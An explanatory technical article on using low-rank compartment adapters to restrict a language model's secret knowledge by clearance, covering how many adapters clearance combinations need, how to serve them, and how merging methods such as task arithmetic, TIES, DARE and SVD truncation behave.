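# Combining compartment adapters for users and AI agents with several clearances

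## What is a compartment adapter, and what changes when someone holds several clearances?

A compartment adapter is a small set of extra weights for a language model. An organisation trains it on one body of restricted information and loads it only for the people or AI agents with clearance for that information. Everyone shares the base model, whose training data included nothing restricted. This lets an organisation fine-tune a model on its secrets without exposing every secret to every user. When each user holds one clearance, the system only has to load the matching adapter. But many people hold several, and two adapters that work well alone can make answers worse when a model uses both.

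### Compartments and clearance sets

The vocabulary comes from government secrecy, where seniority alone does not entitle an official to read a file. Someone who already holds the information must also decide that the official needs it for official duties, which is roughly how NIST, the American standards institute, defines *need-to-know*. A compartment turns such decisions into a standing arrangement. It is a body of information that everyone needs the same specific permission to see. NIST defines it as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than classification by level can.

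Secrecy levels are ordered, so clearance at one level also meets the level requirement for everything below it, and an organisation with four levels has four kinds of reader. Compartments are nonhierarchical, meaning that permission to see one implies nothing about another. A person may therefore hold any selection of them, called the person's clearance set. If C is the set of all compartments, the clearance set of user u is a subset S_u ⊆ C.

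Organisations often use levels and compartments together. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR, which does research with AI developers and governments, sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", the last of which resembles a compartment. The most detailed scheme for AI companies is in a RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which sets out five security levels for protecting research know-how. From the third level up, documents carry sensitivity labels such as "restricted", and there are also compartments with codewords, each with a list of the named individuals who may enter. At the fifth level, staff in the most sensitive compartments may have access to no other compartment, or at most to a tightly related group, so the problem of several clearances nearly disappears for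 them but remains for people under less strict rules.

The example throughout is an invented laboratory with four compartments: training data (how it collects and filters text), optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training), reinforcement learning (its recipes for training models by reward) and inference hardware (the chips and software that run finished models). One researcher studies how the mix of data affects the stability of training, and holds clearance for training data and optimisers. The laboratory also runs a research agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent is trying to make reinforcement-learning runs cheaper, so it holds clearance for optimisers, reinforcement learning and inference hardware. Both are cleared for optimisers, but each also has clearances the other lacks.

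### Why the secrets go into an adapter

A model fine-tuned on all four compartments would be useful to both of them but not safe for either to use. *Secure LLM inference*, an IBM blog post by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, points out that such a model treats every authenticated user the same. Bloomberg Law's *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (2026) advises companies to match access to a model with access to the data behind it, partly because it is hard to "untrain" a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would likewise confine any model trained on sensitive research documents to the security boundary that the documents came from.

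An organisation could instead tell the model, in its instructions, what to withhold from whom. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, reject this as a complete solution because cleverly worded prompts can override such instructions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs no training and shifts the model's internal representations towards what the user may see. But every user gets the same weights, so if those weights contain secrets, protection depends on the shift working every time. With retrieval, the more familiar alternative, documents stay outside the model and the system fetches only permitted ones. Venkatesh and colleagues think retrieval is inadequate when a task needs complex reasoning over the material, but they offer no measurements to support this.

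Adapters protect information by leaving it out of the model. If the reinforcement-learning adapter is not in use, for example, no prompt can extract its contents.

### What a low-rank adapter is

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns takes a list x of d_in numbers and returns Wx, a list of d_out numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and adds a correction to it:

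W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA.

Here B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, where r is the rank, often 8, 16 or 64. For an input x the model computes Wx + B(Ax). A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands those to d_out numbers. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed constant, which one can fold into B. Training changes only A and B and leaves W as it was, so removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

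A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-16 pair for it has only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072. The same arithmetic gives the size of a whole adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. Each of the model's 32 layers contains seven such matrices.

| Matrix in each layer | Input width | Output width | Parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
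| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 294,912 |

That makes 1,310,720 parameters per layer and 41.9 million in all, about 0.5% of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up 84 megabytes, against about 16 gigabytes for the base model. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) puts its adapters below 0.1% of the base model's parameters, but it also reports using rank 64 on all linear layers, which for Llama-2-7B comes to roughly 160 million parameters, or 2.4%. Even at that size, the invented laboratory's four adapters would fit on a laptop.

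All four adapters change the same frozen matrices, so their corrections have the same shape and can be added. With two adapters, the result is W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. The combined model may answer poorly, because each correction was trained without the other present. Damage to one adapter's learned behaviour by another is usually called interference.

### Quality and isolation

Whatever the laboratory loads for its researcher has to pass two tests. The quality test applies to the permitted compartments. The combined model should answer questions on training data roughly as well as the training-data adapter does alone, and likewise for optimisers. The isolation test requires that no answer depend on a compartment outside the clearance set. If the laboratory replaced every document in the reinforcement-learning compartment with a different one and retrained whatever used that compartment, nothing the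 researcher receives should change.

Either test is easy to pass if the other is ignored. Giving everyone the base model with no adapter isolates the compartments perfectly, but no one gains any knowledge from them. A single adapter trained on all four compartments may answer very well, but it doesn't protect any compartment's data from users who lack clearance.

Jayaraman and colleagues define isolation formally. They call a compartment a "security domain", and a response is relevant to a user's clearance set if the model generates it with the parameters that the permitted domains affected, plus parameters that belong to no domain. Enforcement is correct if and only if every response to every user is relevant in this sense. The system, never the user, keeps the record of who may see what. Correctness depends on which weights are in use, so an engineer can check it without statistics by examining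 how the system maps users to adapters.

The arrangement relies on the base model being clean, but a base model that meets that definition may still reveal an AI laboratory's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note in passing that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations used to make it. A base model trained with the secret optimiser, but on no documents about it, would count as clean, yet someone who could copy the weights might still learn something about the optimiser. The arrangement is safer if users can only send queries and receive text.

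Jayaraman and colleagues propose a game for auditing a running system. The auditor logs in as a user cleared for some domains and asks a question about them, then logs in as a user cleared for entirely different ones and asks the same question. The gap between the two results is the "access advantage". Two metrics measure it on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means better separation. The Utility Gap Index (UGI) is the difference between a model's task scores on one compartment's data when that compartment is active and when another is. The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) is how well a membership-inference test, which guesses whether a given text was in a model's training data, can tell which compartment's data the active adapter was trained on.

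These measures have two limits when people hold several clearances. First, the auditor must compare users whose sets do not overlap, because shared compartments shrink the gap even when enforcement is perfect. Comparing the researcher with the research agent would mislead, for example, because they are both cleared for optimisers. Second, a small gap can come from either leakage or an adapter that learned little, so even when the UGI is good, the auditor still needs to check quality against the single adapters.

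The published results for users with one clearance are encouraging. They show that separate adapters hold separate knowledge and that withholding one has a visible effect. Fleshman and colleagues trained one adapter for each of 21 websites and had models complete documents from those sites. They scored the completions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token (a word or word fragment), so lower is better. Mistral-7B scored 1.9 with the right adapter available and 28.2 when the system barred that adapter and used the next most suitable one. For Gemma-7B, the score rose from 3.1 to 68.0. Jayaraman and colleagues found utility gaps of up to about 0.50 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that they divided into ten domains.

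### Four ways to serve a clearance set

The laboratory could train a union adapter for its researcher, which is a single adapter trained on the pooled documents of both compartments. It could merge the two existing adapters into one computed from their weights. It could use joint activation, which runs both adapters at once and combines their outputs inside the model. Or it could use routing, which chooses for each query or token which permitted adapters to use and how much weight to give each.

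Jayaraman and colleagues tried the union adapter, merging and joint activation, and preferred the union adapter for quality, although it needs a training run for every combination that occurs. The other access-control systems mostly route queries to adapters. Fleshman and colleagues rank adapters by how closely a query resembles each one's training text and exclude those the user may not use. *AC-LoRA* also retrieves adapters by similarity and permission, and when it retrieves several, it weights their responses by similarity. In the IBM system of Venkatesh and colleagues, a gateway checks the user's role and department, then sends the query to the permitted adapter that fits it best. A user with no matching permission gets the base model alone.

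*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) instead assigns adapters to disclosure policies, such as revealing personal data in full or masking it, and a secret token unlocks exactly one adapter. This suits a hospital deciding how much of a record to show, but it doesn't cover a researcher whose question draws on two bodies of knowledge.

### What the evidence consists of

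*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) states that work on access control in language models "remains limited". Newer papers have appeared since, but few studies are relevant to holding several clearances. Those studies mostly use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models a leading laboratory would use for its own research, and they use public text in place of secrets. The published experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues use five public datasets, including news stories and science questions, and Fleshman's group uses text from websites that include a hotel-booking service and a physics-and-biology publisher. Compartments at an AI laboratory would probably resemble one another more than these do, which could make it harder to pick the right adapter for a query.

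Most of what is known about merging adapters and interference between them comes from a much larger literature on combining adapters where no secrets are involved. Its findings don't fully apply to compartment adapters. Fleshman and colleagues observe that AdapterSoup, one of the closest earlier methods, combines adapters to handle queries outside every adapter's subject. Someone with two clearances usually wants accurate recall of the material those clearances cover.

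There is also little practical experience to draw on. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes an internal Google coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data, but a limited search found no public account of an AI laboratory that divides its secrets among compartment adapters. The closest public tool, from IBM, is open-source and designed for ordinary company departments such as finance and engineering.

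## How many adapters are needed if every combination gets its own?

Of the four ways to serve someone with several clearances, the union adapter is the simplest to run. Once the laboratory has trained one adapter on the pooled documents of a clearance set, it only has to add a line to a table that maps the set to that adapter. When the researcher logs in, the system looks up her clearance set (training data and optimisers) and loads the matching adapter. The difficulty is that an organisation may have to train many such adapters and keep them up to date.

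### Why pooling avoids the problem of combining weights

Training an adapter means adjusting ΔW to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Let L₁(ΔW) be the loss on the training-data compartment and L₂(ΔW) the loss on optimisers. Two separate training runs find a ΔW₁ that makes L₁ small and a ΔW₂ that makes L₂ small. Neither run ever measures a loss at the sum ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, so nothing guarantees that the combined model does well on either compartment. The union run instead looks for a single ΔW that minimises

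L₁(ΔW) + L₂(ΔW).

If a training step improves the model on optimisers but damages its knowledge of training data, L₁ rises and later steps tend to lower it again. The two compartments still share a limited number of weights, but conflicts between them arise during training, when they can be corrected. A compartment with ten times as many documents as the other would dominate the sum, so the laboratory may want to repeat the smaller compartment's documents more often.

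The weights of a union adapter depend on every compartment in the pool. If T is the set of those compartments, the system may load the adapter for user u only when T ⊆ S_u. The researcher's adapter would therefore be safe for a colleague who has the same clearances plus reinforcement learning, although it would contain nothing about that subject. It would not be safe for someone cleared only for optimisers.

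### The count

Each compartment is either in a clearance set or not, so n compartments give 2ⁿ possible sets. The empty set needs no adapter because its holder gets the base model alone, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 adapters. The invented laboratory's four compartments therefore need 15: four for single compartments, six for pairs, four for triples and one for the full set. The optimisers compartment is in 2³ = 8 of these sets, because each of the other three compartments can be either included or left out. In general, each compartment is in 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets.

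| Compartments | Non-empty sets | Sets containing any one compartment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 8 | 255 | 128 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |
| 20, with at most three per set | 1,350 | 191 |

Every new compartment doubles the number of sets and adds one, so 20 compartments give 1,048,575 sets. If nobody may hold more than three of the 20, there are only 1,350: 20 single compartments, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

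### Storage is cheap and retraining is not

*DOMBA* (2024) describes training a separate model for each access level as the basic approach to controlling access to language models, though it proposes a different one. Separate 16-gigabyte models for 255 clearance sets would take about 4 terabytes. With adapters, the organisation stores the base model once, so the total is the size of the base model plus the size of an adapter times the number of adapters, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of LoRA. At rank 16, each adapter is 84 megabytes, and 255 of them take about 21 gigabytes. At rank 64 they would take 86 gigabytes, which still fits on an ordinary disk. The million adapters needed for 20 compartments would take 88 terabytes at rank 16.

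Training takes more resources. Jayaraman and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on eight H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, with five passes through the data. Each pass took between a few minutes and a couple of hours, depending on the dataset, so the slowest runs took around ten hours. They ran each configuration only once because of the computation required, and they list the resources needed for union adapters beyond a handful of domains as a limitation.

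Suppose a laboratory has eight compartments of equal size, training time is proportional to the amount of text, and training on one compartment takes an hour on an eight-GPU machine. Training one adapter per compartment takes eight hours. Training an adapter for every combination means training 255 adapters. Each compartment's data is used in 128 of them, so the total is 8 × 128 = 1,024 hours, or about 43 days. The laboratory would need a second machine to retrain them all every month.

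Changes to the data create recurring work. When one compartment's documents change, all 128 adapters that include it are out of date. These adapters cover 4.5 compartments on average, so retraining them all takes 576 hours, or 24 days, whereas with only single-compartment adapters it takes one hour. New documents may not require full retraining, because the laboratory can continue training the existing adapters on them, mixed with some of the old text. Removing a document is harder. If someone filed a reinforcement-learning memo under optimisers by mistake, the reliable remedy is to train every affected adapter again without it.

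Testing grows as well. To check both quality and separation, the laboratory would test each of the 255 adapters on questions from each of the eight compartments, a total of 2,040 test runs. In 1,024 of these, the adapter has been trained on the compartment's material and should answer well. In the other 1,016, it should do no better than an adapter that was never trained on that material.

### Most of the possible sets need no adapter

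An adapter is useful only if some user or agent holds the clearance set it serves, so the number needed cannot exceed the number of users and agents, however many compartments there are. Jayaraman and colleagues say that at most 2ⁿ adapters could be necessary for n compartments, and expect organisations to need far fewer. Rules against holding two particular compartments together would reduce the number further. With eight compartments, one forbidden pair eliminates 64 of the 255 non-empty sets.

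The bound is less useful for AI agents than for staff. A laboratory of 300 people has at most 300 staff clearance sets, but it might start thousands of agents a day. If it gave each agent a set chosen for its task, the number of distinct sets could approach the theoretical maximum.

Assigning clearances by project would keep the number down for both. Everyone on a project to make reinforcement-learning runs cheaper, including the agents, would hold the same three compartments and use the same adapter. Suppose the laboratory with eight compartments uses 27 sets of three compartments each. Training all 27 adapters would take 81 hours under the same assumptions as before. A change to one compartment would affect about ten adapters on average, and retraining them would take about 30 hours. That workload is manageable, but people who work on two projects would either need an adapter for the combined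 set or have to choose one project each time they log in. If they had to choose, they couldn't ask the model a question that draws on both projects. Projects also can't be too broad, because giving every member the same clearances may show some of them material they don't need.

The laboratory could also wait to train an adapter until someone with a new clearance set makes a request. This avoids training adapters for sets that nobody uses. Based on the training times that Jayaraman and colleagues report, the first user might wait from under an hour to around ten hours. In the meantime, the system could offer one of the single adapters or merge the existing ones on demand, with whatever loss of quality that brings.

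The laboratory can also train fewer adapters by covering a large set of compartments with existing adapters for smaller sets. The research agent has clearance for optimisers, reinforcement learning and inference hardware. Suppose the laboratory has already trained one adapter on optimisers and reinforcement learning, and another on reinforcement learning and inference hardware, because other people need them. Together they cover the agent's three compartments, and the system can send each question to the more suitable one. But neither adapter was trained on both optimisers and inference hardware, so if the agent asks whether models trained with the new optimiser lose accuracy in the number format that the inference chips use, each adapter has only half of the relevant knowledge.

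More generally, if the laboratory trains an adapter for every set of up to three compartments, any question that needs at most three compartments can go to an adapter trained on all the ones it needs, no matter how many clearances the asker has. For 20 compartments, that takes 1,350 adapters. Training that many for one person cleared for everything would be wasteful, because a single union adapter would be enough. A cover makes sense when most of the smaller adapters are needed anyway.

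### What is known about real permission sets

Published counts of the distinct permission sets in real organisations are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from research on *role mining*. Under role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "payroll clerk", and assign people to one or more roles. Role mining looks for a small set of roles that would reproduce the permissions people already have. According to *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024), roles reduce administrative work only if there are few of them compared with users and permissions.

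It is tempting to take the number of roles as the number of adapters an organisation needs, but the two can differ. Tripunitara (2024), in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*, gives an example with five users and five permissions, for which the minimum is four roles. One way to reach that minimum is to define role A as permissions 0 and 2, role B as permissions 0 and 1, role C as permission 3 and role D as permission 4:

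| User | Permissions | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | A, B |
| 1 | 0, 2, 3 | A, C |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | A, B, D |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4 | B, D |
| 4 | 3, 4 | C, D |

If the permissions were compartments, four role adapters would cover everyone, but every user would need at least two of them at once. The adapters would then have to be combined, which union training was meant to avoid. To give each user a single adapter, the organisation needs five, because all five permission sets are different.

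The minimum number of roles is also harder to compute than the number of distinct clearance sets. Finding the smallest set of roles is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Tripunitara found exact minimum solutions for more than half of the inputs in a recent benchmark collection and used approximate methods for the rest. Counting distinct clearance sets requires only sorting the list of users by what they may see and removing duplicates, so any organisation with an up-to-date access list can find out how many union adapters it would need before training any.

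The best-known public data on access come from Amazon. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), which develops software for inferring access rules, used a release with about 30,000 users and three types of permission, the largest of which has about 20,000 permissions. The paper justifies training on a sample of 30% of the users by arguing that organisations with role-based access usually have far fewer roles than users, so they assign only a small fraction of the possible permission sets. If there are many more users than assigned sets, many users must have identical permissions.

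That argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a count. A few roles can still produce many permission sets, because people can hold several roles. Twenty roles that combine freely allow over a million sets, far more than 30,000 people could hold. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) describes an Amazon dataset with more than 36,000 users and 27,000 permissions. Some users with identical recorded attributes have different permissions, so job descriptions may be a poor guide to the number of distinct sets.

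Compartments are much coarser than these permissions, though. Two engineers who can log in to different servers count as different in the Amazon data, but at an AI laboratory they might be cleared for the same two compartments. With a few hundred staff and perhaps a dozen compartments, many staff would probably share the same set. The laboratory would then probably need tens of adapters, unless it tailors clearances to each agent's task, but no published data from an AI laboratory confirm this.

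### Serving many adapters from one base model

Even a few dozen adapters would be inconvenient if each needed its own server. An organisation can add BA to W in advance so the adapted model runs as fast as the base model, but this produces a full copy of the model that only one clearance set can use. If the organisation keeps W and the adapters separate instead, the server can compute Wx for a whole batch of requests together, since W is the same for everyone, and add B(Ax) using each request's own adapter.

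Two systems from 2023 made this practical on data-centre hardware. Punica introduced a GPU routine that does the calculations for many different adapters within one batch. S-LoRA kept thousands of adapters in the server's main memory and copied them to the GPU as requests needed them. *EdgeLoRA* (2025), designed for smaller devices, also groups requests in a batch that use the same adapter, does their adapter calculations in one operation and returns the results to their original places in the batch. Colleagues with the same clearance set would benefit because their requests would use the same adapter.

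GPU memory is the main constraint. The 255 adapters for eight compartments total 21 gigabytes and would fit beside a 16-gigabyte base model on an 80-gigabyte H100. The rank-64 versions would not all fit, so the server would have to keep some in main memory. Copying one to the GPU takes roughly 14 milliseconds over a 25-gigabyte-per-second link. A user wouldn't notice one copy, but many copies on a busy server can delay everyone's requests.

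Recent systems reduce the delay by placing adapters more carefully. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) presents LoRAServe, which distributes adapters among servers by their rank and popularity. The paper reports up to twice the throughput of earlier systems and up to nine times less waiting for the first token. It also finds that adapters of different ranks slow one another down when they share a server, so a laboratory that gave higher ranks to larger clearance sets would have to plan for this. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes compressing thousands of adapters so that they load with almost no delay, and predicting which adapters users will need and fetching them early. For compartments, the laboratory would have to compress each adapter separately, because a compression fitted to several adapters jointly could make each depend on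 secrets from the others.

In the largest recent single-GPU demonstration, *Scute* (2026) served 1,024 adapters, all much smaller than LoRA adapters, from an RTX A6000 workstation card. Half were (IA)³ adapters, which rescale some of the model's internal values, and half were VeRA adapters, which share one pair of matrices and differ only in small vectors. Each adapter took up a few megabytes of its own, compared with 0.34 gigabytes for a rank-64 LoRA. The system sustained 1.5 times the request rate that the same adapters allowed after conversion to LoRA, with a target of one second for the first token and at most a tenth of a second for each later one. Serving speed therefore does not rule out a thousand clearance sets, provided that adapters this small can hold a compartment's contents, which the test did not examine.

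A union adapter also means that each request uses only one adapter. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that requests to an image generation service took 23.6 seconds on average with no adapter, 39.2 with one, 40.4 with two and 44.7 with three. Going from one adapter to three added 14%. If language models behave similarly, saving time on each request is a minor reason to train union adapters, and the main consideration is the quality of the answers.

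## How are several adapters merged into one?

A laboratory that can't afford a training run for every clearance set can merge the adapters it already has. Merging usually takes seconds or minutes, and most methods don't need the original documents. When one compartment's documents change, the laboratory retrains that compartment's adapter and repeats the merge for each clearance set that includes the compartment.

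All the adapters must be trained on exactly the same base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked a random sample of 80 public adapters for a matching base model and for an update large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed. In one merge of adapters for Llama 3.1, one adapter trained on Llama 3 accounted for nearly all of an extra 12-point loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A laboratory that trains its own adapters can prevent this mismatch by recording the base version, but must retrain every adapter whenever it upgrades the base model.

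### A two-by-two example

Suppose a weight matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and each adapter has rank 1. The training-data adapter is B₁ = (2, 0)ᵀ and A₁ = (1, 0), where ᵀ turns a row into a column. The optimisers adapter is B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ and A₂ = (0, 1). Writing diag(a, b) for a matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the updates are

ΔW₁ = B₁A₁ = diag(2, 0) and ΔW₂ = B₂A₂ = diag(0, 1).

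The training-data adapter reads only the first input and changes only the first output. The optimisers adapter does the same with the second input and output, at half the strength. Since the two adapters share no inputs or outputs, this should be the easiest case for merging.

### Adding and averaging the updates

The simplest merge is a weighted sum, α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂. In the example, setting both weights to 1 gives diag(2, 1), and setting both to 0.5 gives the average, diag(1, 0.5). *Task arithmetic* adds all the updates and multiplies the total by a single number λ. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites 0.4 as the recommended λ when there is no data for tuning it.

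A plain sum keeps each adapter at full strength, but if several adapters change the model in the same direction, the total change may be larger than any training run produced. An average prevents this by weakening every adapter. The research agent has three clearances, so each of its adapters would be at one third of its training strength.

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Aharon and colleagues added four adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, but at half strength it was 70.5%. None of the four adapters improved GSM8K when used alone, so a merge that had no effect would have scored 70.7%. The test measures how much a merge damages the base model's abilities, but someone with two clearances also needs the merged adapter to retain what each adapter learned from its compartment.

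The weights can also come from a short training run. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) freeze two finished adapters and train only α₁ and α₂, with a separate pair for each layer, for one pass over a small mixture of both datasets. This takes far less compute than training a union adapter, but it requires access to both compartments' documents again, and the laboratory would have to repeat it for every clearance set.

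### Storing the sum exactly

A sum of two low-rank updates is itself low-rank, and there is an exact way to store it. One places the B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices on top of each other:

[B₁ B₂][A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

In the example, the joined B is diag(2, 1), the joined A is diag(1, 1), and their product is diag(2, 1), the same as the sum. To use weights other than 1, one multiplies each B by its α before joining them. This method, concatenation, is exact, but the merged adapter's rank is the sum of the original ranks. Two rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B become one rank-32 adapter of 168 megabytes, and three become a rank-48 adapter of 252 megabytes.

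Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately would keep the rank at 16, and it looks like a harmless shortcut. In the example, the averaged B is (1, 0.5)ᵀ and the averaged A is (0.5, 0.5). Their product has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), whereas the true average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Multiplying out the brackets shows what went wrong:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

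The adapters' own updates have a weight of one quarter instead of one half. The product also contains two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither adapter learned. B₁A₂ makes the second input affect the first output, so a pattern that the optimisers adapter detects triggers a change from the training data adapter. Prabhakar and colleagues call this approach linear merging and note the cross terms.

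The shortcut can also give different merges for two versions of an adapter that behave identically. For example, reversing the signs of both B₁ and A₁ doesn't change the training-data adapter, because the two minus signs cancel in the product. But the averaged factors then give a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.25, 0.25). Using the full products BA avoids this problem.

### Averaging outputs gives the same result

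Instead of merging weights, a server could run both adapters and average their outputs. At a single linear layer, where the model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, this makes no difference:

½(Wx + ΔW₁x) + ½(Wx + ΔW₂x) = Wx + ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x.

The left side averages the two outputs, and the right side applies the averaged update. They are equal for every input. This also holds for a weighted average, as long as the weights add up to 1 and don't change with the input. If the server averages at every linear layer, each layer produces the same output as the matching layer in the merged model, so the final answers are also the same, apart from rounding.

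This makes one finding by Jayaraman and colleagues harder to interpret. They report that averaging the activations of several adapters led to "catastrophic performance degradation beyond two domains", and that merging the adapters' weights was more robust. Averaging itself can't explain the gap. Truncation may be a cause, because their merging method used a singular value decomposition, which can discard part of the update. The two methods may also differ in scale. If one adds the updates and the other averages them, the total change from four adapters differs by a factor of four.

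The remaining possibility is that the averaging took place somewhere other than the linear layers. Two toy networks show why this would matter, though *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) uses them to make a different point. One network multiplies its input by 1 and the other by −1, and both then replace any negative result with zero. For an input of 3, they output 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. Averaging the weights first gives a multiplier of 0, so the output is 0. Averaging just after the multiplication, before negative results are replaced, also gives 0. A comparison between merging and output averaging is hard to interpret unless the reader knows where the average was taken, at what scale, and whether anything was truncated.

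### Cutting the result back to a small rank

Many merging methods aim to return an adapter no larger than the ones they started with. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one direction in the input, vᵢ, to one direction in the output, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the piece's strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. Truncated SVD keeps only the first r pieces. No other matrix of rank r comes closer to the original, measured by the sum of the squared differences between entries.

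The average in the example, diag(1, 0.5), has singular values 1 and 0.5, so cutting it to rank 1 leaves diag(1, 0). This keeps 80% of the sum of squared entries (1 out of 1.25), which is a good approximation by the usual measure, but the lost 20% is everything the optimisers adapter contributed.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Compress then Merge*, describe this as a general weakness of merging first and truncating afterwards. Adapters differ greatly in the size of their updates, and truncation preserves more of the large updates, whether or not they are more useful. In their tests on eight image-classification tasks, truncation reduced one method's average from 75.9% to 65.7% of the accuracy the separate adapters achieved. It disproportionately harmed the adapters with the smallest updates.

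Such differences in size are easy to find. The four adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged had overall norms (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) of 16.6 for maths, 1.7 for code, 1.6 for medicine and 1.1 for general language tasks. If their updates overlapped little, the maths adapter would account for about 98% of the total sum of squares. A laboratory could expect similar differences if one compartment has far more documents than another, or if the compartments' teams train with different settings. It can compute the norms before merging and rescale any adapter whose norm is far from the others.

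Even so, Jayaraman and colleagues chose an SVD-based merge for their access-control system after trying TIES and DARE, because they found it more accurate and stable. Truncating the SVD can also remove noise, which may partly explain their choice.

### TIES and DARE

Jayaraman and colleagues tried two alternatives, both of which work on individual entries of the updates. They address a problem that the example leaves out, where two adapters change the same entry in opposite directions. If the training data adapter raises an entry by 0.6 and the optimisers adapter lowers it by 0.4, the average is an increase of 0.1, which is far from the change either adapter learned.

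TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

1. *Trim.* In each adapter separately, keep the entries with the largest absolute values, typically the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. *Elect a sign.* For each entry, add up the remaining values across adapters. The sign of the total becomes the sign of the merged entry.
3. *Merge.* Average only the values that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros. Then multiply the result by a scaling factor λ.

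For the values 0.6 and −0.4, the elected sign is positive and the merged entry is 0.6, so the training data adapter's change is kept in full and the optimisers adapter's is dropped. With only two adapters, TIES keeps the value with the larger magnitude whenever the signs disagree, so most disagreements will be settled in favour of an adapter with generally larger updates. In the two-by-two example, the signs don't disagree. If trimming removes neither nonzero entry and λ is 1, TIES returns diag(2, 1), because averaging without the zeros leaves each adapter's entry at full strength.

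DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about one entry in ten survives and becomes ten times as large. Another rule, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then combines the thinned-out updates. At p = 0.9, two adapters both keep a given entry only 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict.

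The method replaces an entry δ with δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and with zero otherwise, so its expected value is still δ. A linear layer's output is a sum of entries multiplied by inputs, so its expected value doesn't change either. A single draw can still be far off, because the standard deviation of an entry is |δ| × √(p/(1 − p)), or three times the entry's original size at p = 0.9. Across a row of 4,096 equal contributions, these errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 5%. They don't cancel in the two-by-two example, where the training-data entry becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, although its expected value is 2.

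Both methods assume that most of an update is redundant. Yadav and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for eleven tasks performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their weight changes. Yu and colleagues could often delete 90% of the changes with little effect. DARE worked when fine-tuning had changed weights by no more than about 0.002, but it failed after continued pretraining, in which a model trains on large amounts of new text and its weights can shift by around 0.03. Yu and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. A compartment adapter has to store facts that were not in the base model's training data, which makes its training more like continued pretraining. A laboratory should therefore test how much of each adapter it can delete before using either method.

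It also matters whether the software trims the entries of A and B or those of their product. Prabhakar and colleagues apply TIES and DARE to A and B. Reversing the signs of both factors leaves the adapter unchanged, so when TIES chooses one sign for each entry, it may be resolving a disagreement that doesn't exist between the adapters themselves.

### Putting adapters in shared coordinates

A rule that compares entries works best if each entry has roughly the same role in every adapter. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* finds that this is less true of LoRA than of full fine-tuning. Given the same inputs, the updates from fully fine-tuned models produce similar patterns of activity, while those from LoRA models produce much less similar ones. The paper suggests that this happens because a low-rank adapter can use only a few directions, which training fits to that adapter's own data.

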